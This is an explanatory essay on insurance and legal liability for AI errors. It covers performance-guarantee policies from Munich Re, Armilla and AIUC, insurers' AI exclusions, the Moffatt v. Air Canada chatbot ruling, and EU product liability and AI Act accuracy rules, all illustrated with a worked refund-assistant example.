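A supplier that can't bear the risk of a bad year can buy insurance. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sold its first policy on an AI model's performance in 2018, for a fraud detector. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its current product, aiSure, lets an AI company insure the performance guarantee it gives its customers, and lets a company that uses AI insure its own model. Nobody has to be legally at fault for the policy to pay.

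Insurance for AI errors usually pays out when a model's measured performance falls short of a target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, and Munich Re began offering up to €15 million of cover for models that miss an agreed target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave three possible targets: valuing a property within 10% of its sale price, finding 95% of defects on a production line, or detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy states the target, and the insurer and its client compare the model's predictions with what later happened.

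In these examples, the right answer can be checked against a fact, such as the price a house eventually sells for. Many refund decisions can't be checked this way, because the right answer is whatever an experienced member of staff would decide.

Munich Re first examines how the client builds and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or a weak update process. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to miss its target, and sets the premium according to the model's quality and stability. According to the research firm Emerj, Munich Re also works with clients to determine where a model can be used, and examines whether the people who label the data will keep labeling it the same way. If they became more lenient, the model's measured accuracy could change even if its answers stayed the same.

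With insurance, a supplier can guarantee better performance than any model could achieve. Munich Re acknowledges that no model can be perfect, yet it gives the example of an AI company that guarantees its detector will catch every fraudulent transaction. If the detector misses one, the insurer pays. A supplier can soundly promise that somebody will pay for every failure, provided that whoever must pay has the money, but it can't truthfully promise that no failures will happen.

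Munich Re has also described a policy with a different trigger, for a bank that uses its own AI to value houses. The policy pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This holds the model to the same standard as the professionals it replaces, but each claim may involve an argument about what a competent valuer would have done.

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, explains why language models are harder to insure. One model does many tasks with different success rates, a query may have several acceptable answers, and the model's maker can change it without telling the application's developer. The paper therefore recommends testing the model on a single specified task. The developer should restrict the topics and format of queries, define what counts as false information, and test a representative sample of the permitted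 inputs. The insurance would pay only if there was damage and the model had also missed its target.

The paper also proposes that the insurer could pause the cover, change the target or change the fee if the underlying model gets worse. Pausing would protect the insurer from a predictable loss but leave the retailer without cover when it most needs it. A buyer should therefore find out whether a new model version, a new language or a rewritten returns policy would suspend the cover, and who has to report the change.

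Armilla, another company in this market, sells liability insurance for damage caused when an AI system fails to perform as intended. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the policy, led by the Lloyd's of London underwriter Chaucer, covers false outputs, gradual decline in performance and the cost of defending legal claims. Performance is again measured against a starting point, so in an example from *AI Insurance Emerges as Chatbot Failures Highlight New Liabilities*, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a claim.

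For the refund assistant, such a fall would mean 1,500 errors a month instead of 500. If the policy covered only the decline, the retailer would still bear the usual €10,000 a month, and it might get nothing for a fall to 93%. An insurer has a good reason to leave such a gap, because if staff audit 300 requests a month, an unchanged assistant will score below 95% in over 40% of months by chance. If the policy paid only when the audit score was below 92%, an unchanged assistant would trigger a payment in only about 1% of months, while a real fall to 90% would trigger one in about 85%.

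The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to tests of whether an AI agent meets the company's own standard, AIUC-1. This insurance can reduce errors as well as pay for them, because a company may have to fix weaknesses to pass the tests before cover begins. But a certificate reflects the agent and the tests at a particular time, so an update can make it out of date.

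### Exclusions for AI losses

Most companies don't have special AI insurance and would rely on their ordinary policies. Insurers wrote many of these before generative AI was common, and the policies neither mention nor exclude it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) calls this cover "silent". Whether a claim is paid may then depend on the old wording. For example, if an attacker uses a message to manipulate a language model, a cyber policy may pay only if that counts as unauthorised access to a computer system.

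The paper lists 14 products that expressly cover some AI losses, six traditional kinds of policy that may cover them without mentioning AI, and six sets of actual or expected exclusions. These counts show the variety of policies, not how many companies hold each kind, so a product with a low coverage limit counts the same as an exclusion used across a national market.

Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI more widely. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Approval lets an insurer add the exclusion but doesn't require it to, so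 this figure doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

CSIS gives several reasons for the retreat. Insurers have little data on how often AI losses occur or how large they could be. They also can't see which models a customer runs or whether it has safety controls. Customers who expect the most trouble may be the most eager to buy, which would leave insurers with riskier customers than they priced for. A single failure in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, just as a faulty update would affect all 100 customers in the earlier example.

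Specialist insurers do cover AI, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be ample for the retailer but small for a bank or a large model supplier. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. The value of a supplier's promise of compensation is therefore limited by its ability to pay, especially if many customers claim at once.

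The think tank fears that companies will treat uninsurable uses of AI as forbidden. This is plausible for hospitals or for contractors whose clients demand proof of insurance. It is less plausible for a retailer whose typical loss is €20, because the retailer can pay for ordinary errors itself and cap any single payment.

### A chatbot's wrong answer in court

A business can't escape responsibility to its own customers by using a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website, which the chatbot had linked to, said that Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. The airline refused his application.

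Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

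The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement. It awarded him about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees, about C$812 in total.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't make a company liable for every false statement from its chatbot, because Moffatt had to show that he relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. A clear warning beside the answer might have weakened his case, although a company that offers a chatbot for advice on fares can't easily expect customers to ignore that advice.

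The tribunal did not rule on the company that supplied the technology. If the refund assistant promised a shopper a refund and the retailer lost a similar case, the retailer could recover the money only under its contract with the supplier. Under standard terms like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the retailer would probably bear the loss itself.

### European law on software and accuracy

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) gives people stronger rights if a product injures them. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries had until that date to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, but the injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and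 caused the damage.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability if the defect didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, if an update made an automated car hit a pedestrian, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. But a product isn't defective merely because a better version comes out later.

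Proving a defect in a learned system could be very difficult. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It may also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. Courts will have to decide how the defence applies when a model fails on an input nobody had thought to test, even though everybody knew that such inputs probably existed.

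Contract terms can't exclude this liability to an injured person. However, the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A shopper wrongly denied a €50 refund has suffered a purely financial loss, so she would have to rely on contract or consumer law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the retailer can't use it to recover its own losses from the supplier.

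Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup arrangements. A system that keeps learning in use must be built to limit the risk that its own biased outputs affect its later training.

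The Act sets no general minimum, such as 95%, because a suitable level depends on the purpose. It requires providers to declare a measured result, which buyers can use to compare products, but this doesn't guarantee that each output is correct. How informative the result is also depends on the choice of test cases.

The duty covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, so it would probably not apply to an ordinary refund assistant. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that new legislation had delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

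### Should suppliers guarantee outputs?

*Enterprise AI has a trust problem* (Strauss, 2026) argues that business customers need contractual guarantees of outputs instead of a promise of best efforts. There is a good economic case for this, because the supplier knows more about its product than the buyer does and controls most of the updates. It also sees failures across many customers, so it may discover a fault long before any one of them could.

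A guarantee can also help a buyer tell products apart. If two suppliers claim 95% accuracy but one achieves only 90%, publishing the false figure without a guarantee costs the weaker supplier nothing. A promise to pay €20 per error would cost it an average of €2 per request, while the honest supplier would pay €1. The weaker supplier would have to raise its price, lose money or decline to make the promise.

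The opposing argument is that suppliers would make empty promises. They could set the target at 80%, which the refund assistant always exceeds, or exclude any unclear request. They could also offer to return the fee for each wrong answer. At five cents a request, that would pay the retailer €25 a month towards errors that cost it €10,000.

A strict duty to guarantee every output could also keep useful products off the market. If staff take five minutes over each request, the assistant saves about 833 hours a month. At €25 an hour, that saves the retailer about €20,800, while the assistant's errors and fees cost it €10,500. The assistant is therefore worth having at 95% accuracy, even if staff would have made no mistakes. But a supplier earning five cents a request might refuse to sell it under unlimited liability, because one mistaken refund of €10,000 would equal the fees from 200,000 requests.

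But paying €20 per error wouldn't make this product unprofitable. The supplier could charge €1.05 a request, and the retailer would still save about €10,300 a month on average. The danger comes from unlimited losses and from changes the supplier can't foresee or control. A contract can cap each payment, define the permitted requests and let either side renegotiate when the returns policy changes. It can also make the supplier pay the full cost of regressions caused by its own updates, up to an agreed limit.

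The company selling the finished refund assistant is better placed to make such a promise than the maker of the underlying model. The seller knows the returns policy, can restrict the inputs and can measure refund errors. The model's maker sells the same service for recipes, legal research and computer code, and earns a few cents whether a mistake costs its customer €20 or €20 million. It can more reasonably promise things that don't depend on the customer's task, such as notice before it changes a model, continued access to a pinned version and prompt disclosure of faults.
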